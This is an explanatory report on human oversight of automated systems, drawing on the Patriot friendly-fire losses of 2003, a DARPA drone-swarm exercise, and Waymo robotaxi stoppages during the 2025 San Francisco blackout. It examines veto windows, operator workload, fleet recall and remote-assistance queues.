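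The order to hold fire had reached the batteries and put them on standby, but it left their computers in automatic mode. ISO's rule for factory machinery is that resetting an emergency stop must not itself restart the machine. On a Patriot in automatic mode with a target on its screen, however, lifting the standby was enough to make it fire. Switching the computers to semi-automatic as well would have kept the system from firing when the standby was lifted, but it would also have slowed the response to a real ballistic missile.

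The tactical director could still have aborted after launch. An Army board decided that the director had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thinks this was hindsight bias. He gives no timings, but the director would have had to notice an engagement that nobody had meant to start, work out that the target was false, and cancel it while the missile was in the air.

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically authorised the shot. No Patriot fired again during the invasion. Hawley points out that this was partly luck, because no more ballistic missiles arrived, and permission would often have come too late to intercept one. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

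### Too much trust or too little information

One explanation for the losses is automation bias, meaning that the crews believed the machine when they should have doubted it. Another is that they lacked the information to check it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found evidence for both. The batteries ran largely automatically, and operators were trained to trust the software. The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems also did not share a common picture of the airspace, so a battery could be "very much alone".

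The value of a longer veto window depends on which explanation is right. If the crews trusted the display too much, five minutes would have been little better than one, since they would have spent the extra four looking at a symbol they already believed. If they lacked information, more time would have helped only if they could use it to learn more. Repeated challenges to a broken transponder would have brought no reply, but a call to headquarters through the neighbouring battery might have revealed that a Tornado was returning.

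In the Tornado's case, delay would probably have worked simply because the computer was about to correct its error. Waiting would probably have been enough even for a crew that was not sceptical or well informed. This supports building in a pause where the threat allows one, but only for errors that correct themselves.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the F/A-18 shootdown. The tactical director was not deferring to the machine and had not yet decided to fire, but either did not know, or forgot under pressure, what the "ready" order would do. A pause between "ready" and launch might have exposed the misunderstanding, and a shared radar picture might have shown that no other radar was detecting a missile. But the crew did not use the time that remained after launch, so extra seconds alone might not have saved White.

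Missing information seems to explain the Tornado shootdown better than excessive trust does. The British inquiry found that a working encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the engagement, however trusting the crew was. Trust made things worse because it gave the crew no reason to wait. Hawley puts more weight on trust and training. He had been warning about them for a decade and may have been inclined to see the losses as confirmation, but the Defense Science Board also criticised the training.

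*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) focuses on earlier flaws in how armed forces buy systems and develop software, and uses the Patriot losses as one of its four cases. The overly broad missile criteria fit this account well, and a veto window of any length would not have corrected them.

There was also a problem of numbers. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, against nine ballistic missiles that the Patriots had to engage. With 60 fire units in the area, there were at most about 2.5 million occasions for a battery to misjudge a friendly aircraft:

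41,000 sorties × 60 fire units = 2,460,000

Two fatal errors in 2.46 million is less than one in a million, although the true rate was higher because no battery saw every flight. But two of the eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, a system can identify nearly all of it correctly and a large share of its engagements can still be mistakes. Crews who had been told only that the system was reliable would have had no reason to expect such a large share.

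A more recent loss suggests that better connections are not enough. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg, escorting the carrier Harry S. Truman, shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18s and narrowly missed another. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the Navy's investigation blamed several mistakes made in quick succession, on top of long-standing problems with hurried training and faulty equipment. By the time commanders saw the danger, it was too late to use "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire. Ships in a battle group are linked by radar and radio, as Fortune (2024) noted, so the Gettysburg was far less isolated than the Patriot crew in Kuwait, though the equipment failures make it hard to say how good its information was.

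### When the missile is real

Waiting for a person to decide can also kill people. The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counts eight successes and a probable ninth, and none of the nine missiles caused any damage or deaths. If the crews had held their fire in all eleven engagements, three airmen would have lived, but nine missiles would have come down on places the coalition wanted to protect, at a time when it was worried about chemical warheads.

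A crew that hesitates over a real target risks letting it through, and even one weapon can do a lot of harm. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). Radar never detected that drone, so a faster decision would not have saved them.

Hawley supports highly automated defence against a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive together, because operators who tried to approve each shot would be overwhelmed. Bainbridge advised that failures unfolding within seconds need a reliable automatic response. In 2003, Patriot had to be automatic to be fast enough, but it was not reliable enough to operate unsupervised. Hawley calls this the "dangerous middle ground" of automation.

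The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control. Hawley is less hopeful that operators can use it well, because he thinks people are very poor at supervising automated systems. In 2004, the general who commissioned his study of the losses described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Some of the remedies avoid this trade-off because they reduce the number of false alarms that reach the crew without taking any of the crew's minute. The British inquiry recommended basing the criteria for identifying missiles on the missiles Iraq had. The senior RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry added an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft.

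### The American rule on human judgement

US policy does not require a person to approve every shot. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can differ between a lone track over Kuwait and fifty incoming missiles, so the wording allows both of Patriot's modes.

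It also leaves room for very little judgement. Air defence units had worked for roughly 20 years under a similar requirement, "positive human control". Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined it and it had little effect on how they operated. In practice it could mean "a warm body" at the console. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

The directive is now under revision. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum issued on 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September 2026, and any new version would replace the wording quoted above. A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned the Secretary of Defense in a letter that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire. Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent it,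 including when a person acts on a target recommended by an AI system.

He was particularly concerned about cuts to testing, and Hawley's experience supports that concern. Hawley reports that incidents like those in Iraq kept happening in trials of Patriot software upgrades after 2003, especially when events didn't go as planned and the operators faced a situation they had not trained for.

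## One operator and a swarm of more than a hundred robots

On 16 November 2021, in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, one person in a virtual reality headset sent out 103 small drones and wheeled robots in two hours, some real and some simulated. This was the last field exercise of OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to develop swarms of up to 250 robots to help infantry in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. Its data support that conclusion for ordinary operation, but they also cover an afternoon when drones were falling out of the sky and the commander could not call them back.

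### The swarm and its commander

Two teams took part in the exercise. Adams and colleagues studied the one led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, which brought 44 wheeled robots and 139 drones. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) lists five models, costing about $750 to $3,900 each. The drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery, while the wheeled robots could run for a whole shift. The team added simulated vehicles to some shifts, and the commander gave them orders the same way as real ones.

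DARPA placed machine-readable tags around the town to represent clues, civilians, hostile fighters and bombs. Some tags could remove a vehicle from the exercise over Bluetooth. The swarm had to search the buildings, find a high-value target and secure it.

The commander worked in a cinder-block room and could not see the vehicles directly. The headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town with an icon for each vehicle, and the commander could turn and enlarge the model. Two people took turns as commander, in shifts of 1 to 3.5 hours. Both had helped build the system and used it for three to eight hours a week.

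The commander also had a crew of safety spotters who watched the vehicles in the field, people who changed batteries and ran the central computer, and a team leader who told the commander what to do next. So the claim that one person can supervise a hundred robots means that one person gave the robots their orders while others did this work.

### Giving orders to groups

Before each mission, the team wrote a plan made up of preset "tactics", such as searching a building or patrolling a road. The commander started each stage with a signal and added tactics as reports came in.

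To search a building, for example, the commander selects it and issues the order, which takes as few as two clicks (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023, *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)*). A central program called the dispatcher then picks five suitable drones nearby, four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. Each drone climbs to a randomly assigned height between 25 and 50 metres, plans its own route, searches its part of the building and flies home. The commander can also choose specific vehicles, or every vehicle with a shared label.

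This saves the operator a great deal of attention. Walker and colleagues point out that the effort of steering *n* robots by remote control grows in proportion to *n*, and probably with *n*² if the operator must also coordinate the robots with each other. In an ideal swarm, it would hardly grow at all. The commanders issued an average of 147 tactics per shift in the final exercise, up from 33 in the previous one.

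But a commander who orders "five drones to that building" doesn't learn much about any one drone. Walker and colleagues report that vehicles listed as idle had often failed without the commander knowing. If a vehicle stopped moving, the commander had to guess whether it had crashed, broken down or lost its radio link. The dispatcher could not detect some of these faults either and might assign the same broken vehicle again. The commanders therefore began to pick out vehicles they knew were working, and later in a mission they were often controlling vehicles one at a time, which the tactics were supposed to replace. When they zoomed in on one vehicle, they also lost sight of most of the others.

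The dispatcher also mixed real and simulated drones when it filled an order. One commander had to pick out only simulated drones from the launch area, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The commander said the team was "flying blind" on another occasion, when it kept issuing orders although the vehicles' position reports were arriving at least half a minute late.

Walker and colleagues concluded that they should probably have designed the controls for single vehicles first, then built the group commands on top. Their reason was usability, but designing in that order would also help with stopping a swarm, because someone has to find the vehicles that did not stop.

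### How hard the commanders worked

Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, using heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. An estimate of 60 or more counted as overload. An estimate of 25 or less counted as underload, which means having so little to do that performance may suffer. Adams and colleagues collected 12,181 usable estimates over twelve shifts, four of which were indoors and used only simulated vehicles. They classed 377 estimates, or 3.1%, as overload and none as underload. The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

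These figures are less reliable than they look. The job was mostly visual, but the headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. The noise meter kept failing, and they replaced its missing readings with random values based on the good ones. With only two commanders, both developers of the system, the study provides little evidence of how a newly trained soldier or firefighter would cope.

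Overload was also more common in the busiest periods than overall. On 16 November, a day for distinguished visitors, the commander had to launch every working vehicle at once and keep as many as possible moving. In the first 35 minutes, 16.2% of the estimates were in overload, compared with 4.7% after the visitors had left.

Low workload does not show that the commander is in control, either, because a commander whose orders cannot get through may have little to do. On 18 November, both commanders lost contact with their vehicles at about 14:35. Five minutes later, one commander's estimated workload was 33.6, the lowest of the ten readings that the researchers compared with that commander's own ratings during the shift.

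### How much of the swarm was working

The number of vehicles on the launch pad was always larger than the number that did anything.

| Shift | Commanders | Vehicles available | Vehicles sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November, first 35 minutes | One | 91 real | 74 |
| 16 November, whole shift | One | 91 real, 30 simulated | 103 |
| 18 November, afternoon | Two | 140 real, 50 simulated | 110 |

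On the visitors' day, 17 of the 91 real vehicles, or 19%, did not leave during the first 35 minutes, although the aim was to launch them all. On the afternoon of 18 November, 80 of the 190 vehicles, or 42%, never went out. Not all of these were broken, since commanders sometimes hold vehicles in reserve and the radio network failed repeatedly on the 18th. But some vehicles did fail to start, and Walker and colleagues write that some drones "inevitably crash".

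Walker and colleagues report a peak of 226 vehicles under one commander, but this counts all vehicles connected to the system, including idle ones. On 17 November, one commander had more than 100 vehicles working at the same time, all of them simulated. The evidence that one person commanded a hundred real robots working at once is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Commanding a swarm through this system is still a large advance on steering drones one by one.

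### How many robots one person can serve

Research on fan-out began with robots that each need separate attention. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time (NT), roughly how long it works well unattended. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood develop the idea of fan-out into an equation and a way to measure its terms.

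The reasoning is short. While one robot works alone for NT seconds, the operator can serve NT/IT other robots. Adding the first robot gives:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If a robot works alone for 120 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can serve eight others while it works, which makes nine in all. A round of all nine takes 135 seconds and ends just as the first robot needs help again.

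This leaves the operator no slack, and it assumes that help starts the moment a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that a model must also include the time robots spend waiting, because waits could lead to a system failure. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not yet noticed or understood that something has changed. With a wait of WT seconds, the equation becomes:

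fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With a wait of 15 seconds, the same operator can manage 120/30 + 1 = 5 robots instead of nine.

Adding WT to IT makes most sense when the operator spends the wait working out what is going on, because no other robot gets help during that time. It is a rougher approximation for queueing, because an operator who keeps one robot waiting is usually busy with another.

In a simulation of several identical drones working independently, Cummings and Mitchell found that including waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. They also tested a highly automated system in which the operator steps in only when something needs correcting. Capacity still fell by 36%, even though this design should have removed most of the queueing. For the nine robots in the example, a 67% reduction would leave three, and a 36% reduction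 would leave about six.

When an operator commands robots in groups, fan-out counts groups instead of individual robots. If one 15-second order sets five drones to work for 120 seconds, the first equation gives nine groups, or 45 drones. Walker and colleagues say fan-out no longer applies when the operator treats the whole swarm as one unit. Leaving a swarm alone for a while may even be better, because a new order can disturb it before it has settled into the last one. The advantage of group commands lasts only while the group stays together. If one of the five drones gets stuck above a car park, the operator has to deal with it individually.

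### When all the robots need help together

Both equations describe steady work, in which the robots' requests are spread out over time. In an emergency, the requests tend to arrive together. If nine robots need 15 seconds of attention at the same moment, the last one waits two minutes. With a hundred robots, the last one waits 99 × 15 = 1,485 seconds, or nearly 25 minutes, which is longer than the OFFSET drones could stay in the air. Robotaxi operators faced the same kind of queue during San Francisco's December 2025 blackout.

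Requests coincide because machines share causes of failure, such as weather, a radio network or a faulty component. The shift of 17 November at Fort Campbell had bad weather, radio network trouble and possibly a faulty component. Gusts reached 28 miles an hour, and the team had spent most of the previous hour and a half restarting the radio network. At 13:31 the commander launched a mission plan with 81 real vehicles available, 71 of them drones. The interface was not receiving the vehicles' positions. Almost at once, drones of an older model, the 3DR Solo, began to fall.

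Other team members urged the commander to bring the Solos home, but the commander could not issue orders until the position data returned. The data came back after a change to a communication setting, and at 13:37 the commander started ordering all the Solos to return. This was close to a test of an emergency stop, though Adams and colleagues do not treat it as one. People noticed the trouble quickly and knew what they wanted to do, but most of the six minutes between launch and recall went on restoring the ability to send the order.

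A smaller swarm would have put fewer drones at risk, but the commander would have been just as helpless. Fan-out measures how many robots one person can attend to, and the commander's helplessness did not come from having too many drones to attend to.

The team's leading explanation is that the wind tilted the Solos past a configured limit and they stopped correcting themselves. If so, every Solo had the same weakness and was exposed to the same wind. However, the dispatcher assigned drones to tactics by camera position, regardless of model, and the interface grouped them by tactic, so the drones that needed recalling were probably scattered across several groups on the commander's display. Recalling every drone would have avoided sorting them by model, but it would also have ended the mission for the unaffected ones.

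### Bringing the whole swarm home

The commander could order vehicles to stop or return to the launch area, and could end a tactic by selecting it from a list. To recall a group, the commander selected the vehicles or their shared label and issued the order once. The dispatcher translated the order into instructions and sent them over the radio network, and each vehicle planned its own way back.

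*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the other OFFSET team's interface. The operator drew symbols on a map to give orders and scribbled over a symbol to cancel a tactic and all the smaller tasks it had created. This is useful in a stop command because the operator doesn't have to remember what those tasks were. A separate "Safe Land" command told a drone to find a safe place to land nearby.

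A wheeled robot can simply stand still when told to stop, but a drone that stops in mid-air has to keep hovering, which drains its battery. Its safe state is on the ground, so a halt order alone only delays the need to land.

Landing many drones at once is also hard. Brown and Adams explain that the drones' satellite positioning could be wrong by up to five metres, so the team kept them five metres apart in the launch area. When returning drones blocked each other's paths, they had to hover while they planned a new route. Even if a recall reaches 70 drones in the same second, the last may therefore land much later than the first. People also walked around the launch area changing batteries. They normally waited until it was safe to go in, but in an emergency they would need to get out before the drones arrived.

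A recall order also has to reach the vehicles. The radio needed a clear line of sight to its base station, so buildings and trees regularly cut vehicles off, and vehicles inside a building had no contact. Brown and Adams note that the system had to tolerate such gaps. Vehicles planned their routes on board, so one that missed the recall could presumably continue its task.

A drone that missed a recall still flew home by itself when it finished its task or when its battery fell to a preset level, so its return could be delayed by one flight at most. The battery worked rather like an expiring permission, since it brought the drone back without a message. But the designers chose that level to get drones home before they ran out of power, and a delay of ten minutes or more is a long time in an emergency. A wheeled robot finished its task and waited where it was for a new one. Its battery lasted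 for the whole shift, so it had no comparable time limit.

Confirming that everything has stopped is difficult for the same reason. The other team's interface treated a vehicle as out of contact after seven seconds without a "heartbeat", a regular signal that the vehicle is running. It coloured these vehicles orange, as it did vehicles marked as killed, so a robot out of action could look the same as one still moving behind a building.

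### Newer experiments and the American drone rules

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) reports two laboratory studies in which a total of 34 participants monitored simulated drone swarms whose size changed between episodes. Small changes made little difference to performance. After a small increase, participants still reported the lower workload of the earlier episode, and after a small decrease, they still reported the higher one. Large changes in either direction weakened this carry-over.

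If that holds outside the laboratory, taking a few drones away from a struggling operator may bring little relief at first, and handing over a large part of the swarm would work better. An operator who has just received a few more drones may also underestimate the extra load. The participants only monitored the drones, so the result does not show how quickly they could have recalled them.

Commercial delivery is the most likely setting for one person to oversee a large fleet. Adams told Oregon State University that delivery drones make business sense at scale, but one person will have to be responsible for very large numbers of them. A team from her university has since used a similar method to assess the workload of pilots from Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, in a simulator. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) keeps the overload limit of 60 and counts anything below 20 as underload.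 Underload may be the more common problem for delivery pilots, who could spend hours watching flights that need no intervention, much like Bainbridge's plant operators.

In the United States, the FAA's existing rule for small drones, Part 107, allows one person to fly only one drone at a time unless the agency grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. According to DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules Part 108 explained* (2025), the proposal replaces the usual pilot with a supervisor who makes sure the automation works properly. Companies would have to develop their own training programmes and ensure their staff are qualified and fit for duty, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025).

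A limit on drones per supervisor would mainly prevent overload during steady work. The events of 17 November suggest that a company should also have to show how quickly it can bring down its whole fleet, including drones that have lost contact, and what the supervisor can do when the main interface fails. A company that passed this test with 200 drones might be safer than one that had never tried it with 20.

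An executive order set 2 April 2026 as the deadline for the final rule. On 10 July, the FAA sent the rule to the White House office that reviews regulations. It had not yet made the text public when Harrison (2026) reported the submission in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*.

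## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout, December 2025

A driverless taxi finds its own way and contacts a person only when it needs advice, unlike the Fort Campbell drones, which needed a commander to send them out and call them home. A small staff can therefore support thousands of taxis as long as the requests are spread out. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation left nearly a third of San Francisco without power. Hundreds of cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, were driving among dark traffic lights, and by early evening they were sending requests faster than the staff could answer them. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited for a response.

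### How remote assistance works

Waymo's software does all the driving. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, the software sends a request to a pool of remote assistants, and an available assistant with the right certification takes it. The task may be as simple as checking whether the back seat is clean. If something blocks the lane, the assistant may suggest a path around it. The software compares the suggestion with what the car's sensors detect and can reject it. The assistant then returns to the pool and may help a different car next.

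Waymo described this arrangement in a letter of 17 February 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator investigating the industry's use of remote staff. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) published the letter with other companies' answers. Waymo said its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant replies. Assistants cannot drive the car. A senior team in the United States, which also deals with collisions and the police, has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but at the time of the letter Waymo had used it only in training.

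The latest official figures come from that letter and from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a public statement with the same date.

| Measure | Waymo's figure, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cars in the fleet | About 3,000 |
| Assistants on duty at any time, worldwide | About 70 |
| Average time from request to advice | "A matter of seconds" |
| Median time for a signal to travel one way | 150 milliseconds from American centres, 250 from those abroad |

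That is one assistant for every 43 cars. The fleet has grown since. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a press report of roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, and *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area.

Outsiders cannot work out from these figures how many cars one assistant can support, because that depends on how often the cars need help. Waymo told Markey that this rate was a trade secret. All seven companies he asked refused to disclose it, according to the Office of Senator Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

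The same report casts doubt on whether the software can reject bad advice. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an assistant gave the car incorrect information.

Waymo's cars don't need remote assistance at a working traffic light. Waymo programs them to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car may first request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and it then waits for the answer. Remote assistance acts as an approval gate in these cases, but unlike a waiting coding agent, a car waiting at a junction obstructs other traffic.

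### The evening of 20 December

Most of what is known comes from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides in driverless cars. Waymo (2026) submitted its account on 30 January, after first claiming that the number of stoppages was confidential. The city answered two weeks later with the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which it also filed on behalf of the police, the fire department and the emergency dispatchers.

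| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights go dark. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 2.20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the burning substation and has to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars, because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
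| 5.14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A stopped Waymo car blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5.43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5.55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |
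| 21 December | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the CPUC's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. Some later accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), misreported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice the number in the area. Waymo says that some stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic, and that the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops. Waymo staff or tow trucks retrieved cars in 62 cases. Waymo knows of two more cars that emergency crews moved, but the city counts at least four.

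Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge began. It is unclear what prompted the decision. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the pause to city officials urging residents to stay off the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned one of Waymo's chief executives that day and asked for the cars to be removed immediately, according to The San Francisco Standard's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (2025).

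Stopped cars remained on the roads after Waymo suspended the service. The company told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Dispatchers were still calling Waymo about stopped cars until roughly 8 p.m. The evening peak in the city's reports shows that the stop was still incomplete two hours after the decision. It does not prove that things got worse after the suspension, since people may report a blocked street long after it becomes blocked.

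Neither filing mentions any difficulty in sending orders to the cars. The slow steps were deciding to stop and then getting the cars to a safe place through streets that were already jammed. Both would have been quicker at 3 p.m., when Waymo knew that the outage had reached its own buildings.

### Why the requests piled up

Waymo has not published how long each answer takes or how many assistants were working that evening, so the numbers below are illustrative. They are based on 800 cars, close to the number in the area, and 70 assistants, the figure Waymo reported in February.

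Suppose each car sends a request once every ten minutes, at scattered times, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. That makes 80 requests a minute, which keeps 40 assistants busy. Seventy assistants can handle that load easily, and most cars get help immediately.

Now suppose all 800 cars send their requests at the same moment. The assistants can take 70 every 30 seconds:

800 ÷ 70 = 11.4, so they need 12 rounds

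12 rounds × 30 seconds = 360 seconds

The last cars wait five and a half minutes before anyone looks at their requests, and get their answers after six. The assistants work as fast as before and handle the same 800 requests they would normally get in ten minutes, but the requests now arrive all at once. With the 1,200 cars now estimated for the San Francisco area, the last answer would take nine minutes.

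In a blackout, the cars also keep reaching traffic lights that are out. Seventy assistants can answer 140 requests a minute, so if 800 cars share the answers equally, each car gets one every 5.7 minutes. If a car reaches another dark junction a minute after moving off and requests confirmation again, it waits there for about 4.7 minutes. The queue does not clear until the cars send fewer requests or leave the streets.

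The real queue could have been better or worse than this. Cars did not send a request at every dark light, and Waymo can bring in extra assistants. But the 70 people serve every city where Waymo operates, and stationary cars cause congestion, which causes more stops and presumably more requests.

Robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, staff may have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. An assistant who takes the oldest request first may spend 30 seconds advising a car that cannot move until the one in front does.

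Hiring enough people for the worst hour would be expensive. To answer all 800 requests within a minute, Waymo would need 400 assistants, ten times as many as are busy on a normal day in the example. Waymo mainly chose the cheaper remedy of having the cars send fewer requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars the context to cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. If that removed nine requests in ten, only 80 of the 800 cars would need an answer, and all 80 would get one within a minute. Waymo also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark lights, which should shorten the delay before anyone acts.

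Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days. Without them, the cars could repeat a software mistake at dark junctions across the whole area before a person saw it. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the company has not said how many of those crossings an assistant confirmed, so the figure is only partial evidence of how well the cars would do alone.

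Marking a blackout also does not help when cars block traffic for other reasons. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge in San Francisco's holiday gridlock on the Fourth of July 2026 and blocked traffic. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars caused jams on flooded streets on 18 November.

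Waymo appears to have prepared better for the flood than for the blackout. It told reporters that it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a register of incidents. Taking cars off the road early means fewer can get stuck in a flood or a power cut, but a storm gives more warning than a substation fire.

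### When every car stops safely and the street is blocked

Engineers call the safe state of a driverless car its minimal risk condition, which usually means the car has pulled over and stopped. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that its cars can do this without any connection to remote staff. Waymo's cars also look for a place to pull over if they lose contact with the assistants, as a machine would when its permission expires.

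In the blackout, however, a car could be left waiting at a junction with a working connection because the office was too overloaded to answer its request. A time limit on requests could have made the car treat a long wait like a lost connection and pull over, though in gridlock there may be no free space at the kerb.

The minimal risk condition also concerns one car at a time. A single car stopped with its hazard lights on is unlikely to hit anybody, and other drivers can go around it. But if hundreds of cars stop this way, they can block the routes that everyone else needs.

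Suppose a fire engine has to drive along ten blocks, and a stopped car on any of them is enough to block it. If each block has the same independent chance of being blocked, the chance that the whole route is clear falls quickly:

| Share of blocks with a stopped car in the way | Chance that all ten are clear |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |

These numbers are illustrative too. A real crew can take another street, and stopped cars tend to cluster. But a fleet operator that judges each stop separately will underestimate the harm, because every stop also makes the remaining routes more valuable.

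The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. City officials believe the true number is higher because their staff were too busy to record everything. They also concede that they cannot cleanly separate the harm caused by the cars from that caused by the blackout.

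In a later stoppage in China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan instead of pulling over. A traffic police officer said in a video described by Reuters (2026) that at least 100 cars were affected, and the police blamed a "system failure". Some cars stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026).

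The police reported no injuries, and the doors could be opened from inside, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that some passengers waited for hours and that videos showed other vehicles hitting the stopped cars. One passenger filmed unanswered calls to the company, according to The Star's *Wuhan police* (2026).

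In San Francisco the cars could still drive, and most moved on when they got an answer or worked out what to do. Police in Wuhan described the cars there as unable to move. The Wuhan cars stopped in one of the worst places to do so, and riders could not reach anyone who could help, so it would look like a very effective emergency stop only if judged by how many cars stopped together. China afterwards suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

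### How emergency services reach a fleet

A San Francisco firefighter who finds a driverless car in the way first tries hand signals. If the car does not respond, the firefighter talks to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. A company representative may be able to get the car to move itself. Otherwise, the company can release control, and a firefighter moves the car by hand. Each step takes someone away from the emergency, and the procedure clears only one car at a time.

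Dispatchers can contact a driverless car operator directly in two ways, by calling its hotline for first responders or by sending it an "avoid the area" message about an emergency scene. On 20 December they sent two such messages about the fire near Grant Avenue, at 5.32 and 5.37 p.m., but at 5.53 a dispatcher was still on hold about the car blocking the street.

City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline that evening, lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold. One call took 53 minutes. The blackout made the cars send more requests and also gave dispatchers more reasons to call about them. Dispatchers had also had trouble with the hotline on 8 June 2025, when five calls lasting 38 minutes in total failed to get an effective response and the mayor had to text Waymo.

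The city could not simply order the cars off the road, because state agencies hold most of the power over robotaxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues a permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, and it must approve any expansion into new areas, as the CPUC (2026) explained in an August letter. The CPUC sets further conditions for charging fares. The state can suspend a permit, but suspension is poorly suited to an emergency that develops within an hour. In practice, Waymo had the authority to stop the fleet, and the mayor's influence came from being able to reach its chief executive by phone.

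AB 1777, a 2024 state law, addresses part of the problem. It required operators to have a phone line by 1 July 2026 on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. It also covers geofences, which are digital boundaries used to keep cars away from an emergency scene, according to the county's transport authority (SFCTA, 2026). The person who answers the phone still has to get the car moved, which may mean sending a team through the same traffic. A geofence could do more in a mass stoppage, because one message applies to every car in the area and does not require a staff member to be free.

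City officials wanted to connect their "avoid the area" messages directly to Waymo's software, but at a hearing in March 2026 the company's incident response manager would not commit to it. The city also asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, along with joint exercises to test them. Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that new rules needed to address.

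### Waymo's defence and its crash record

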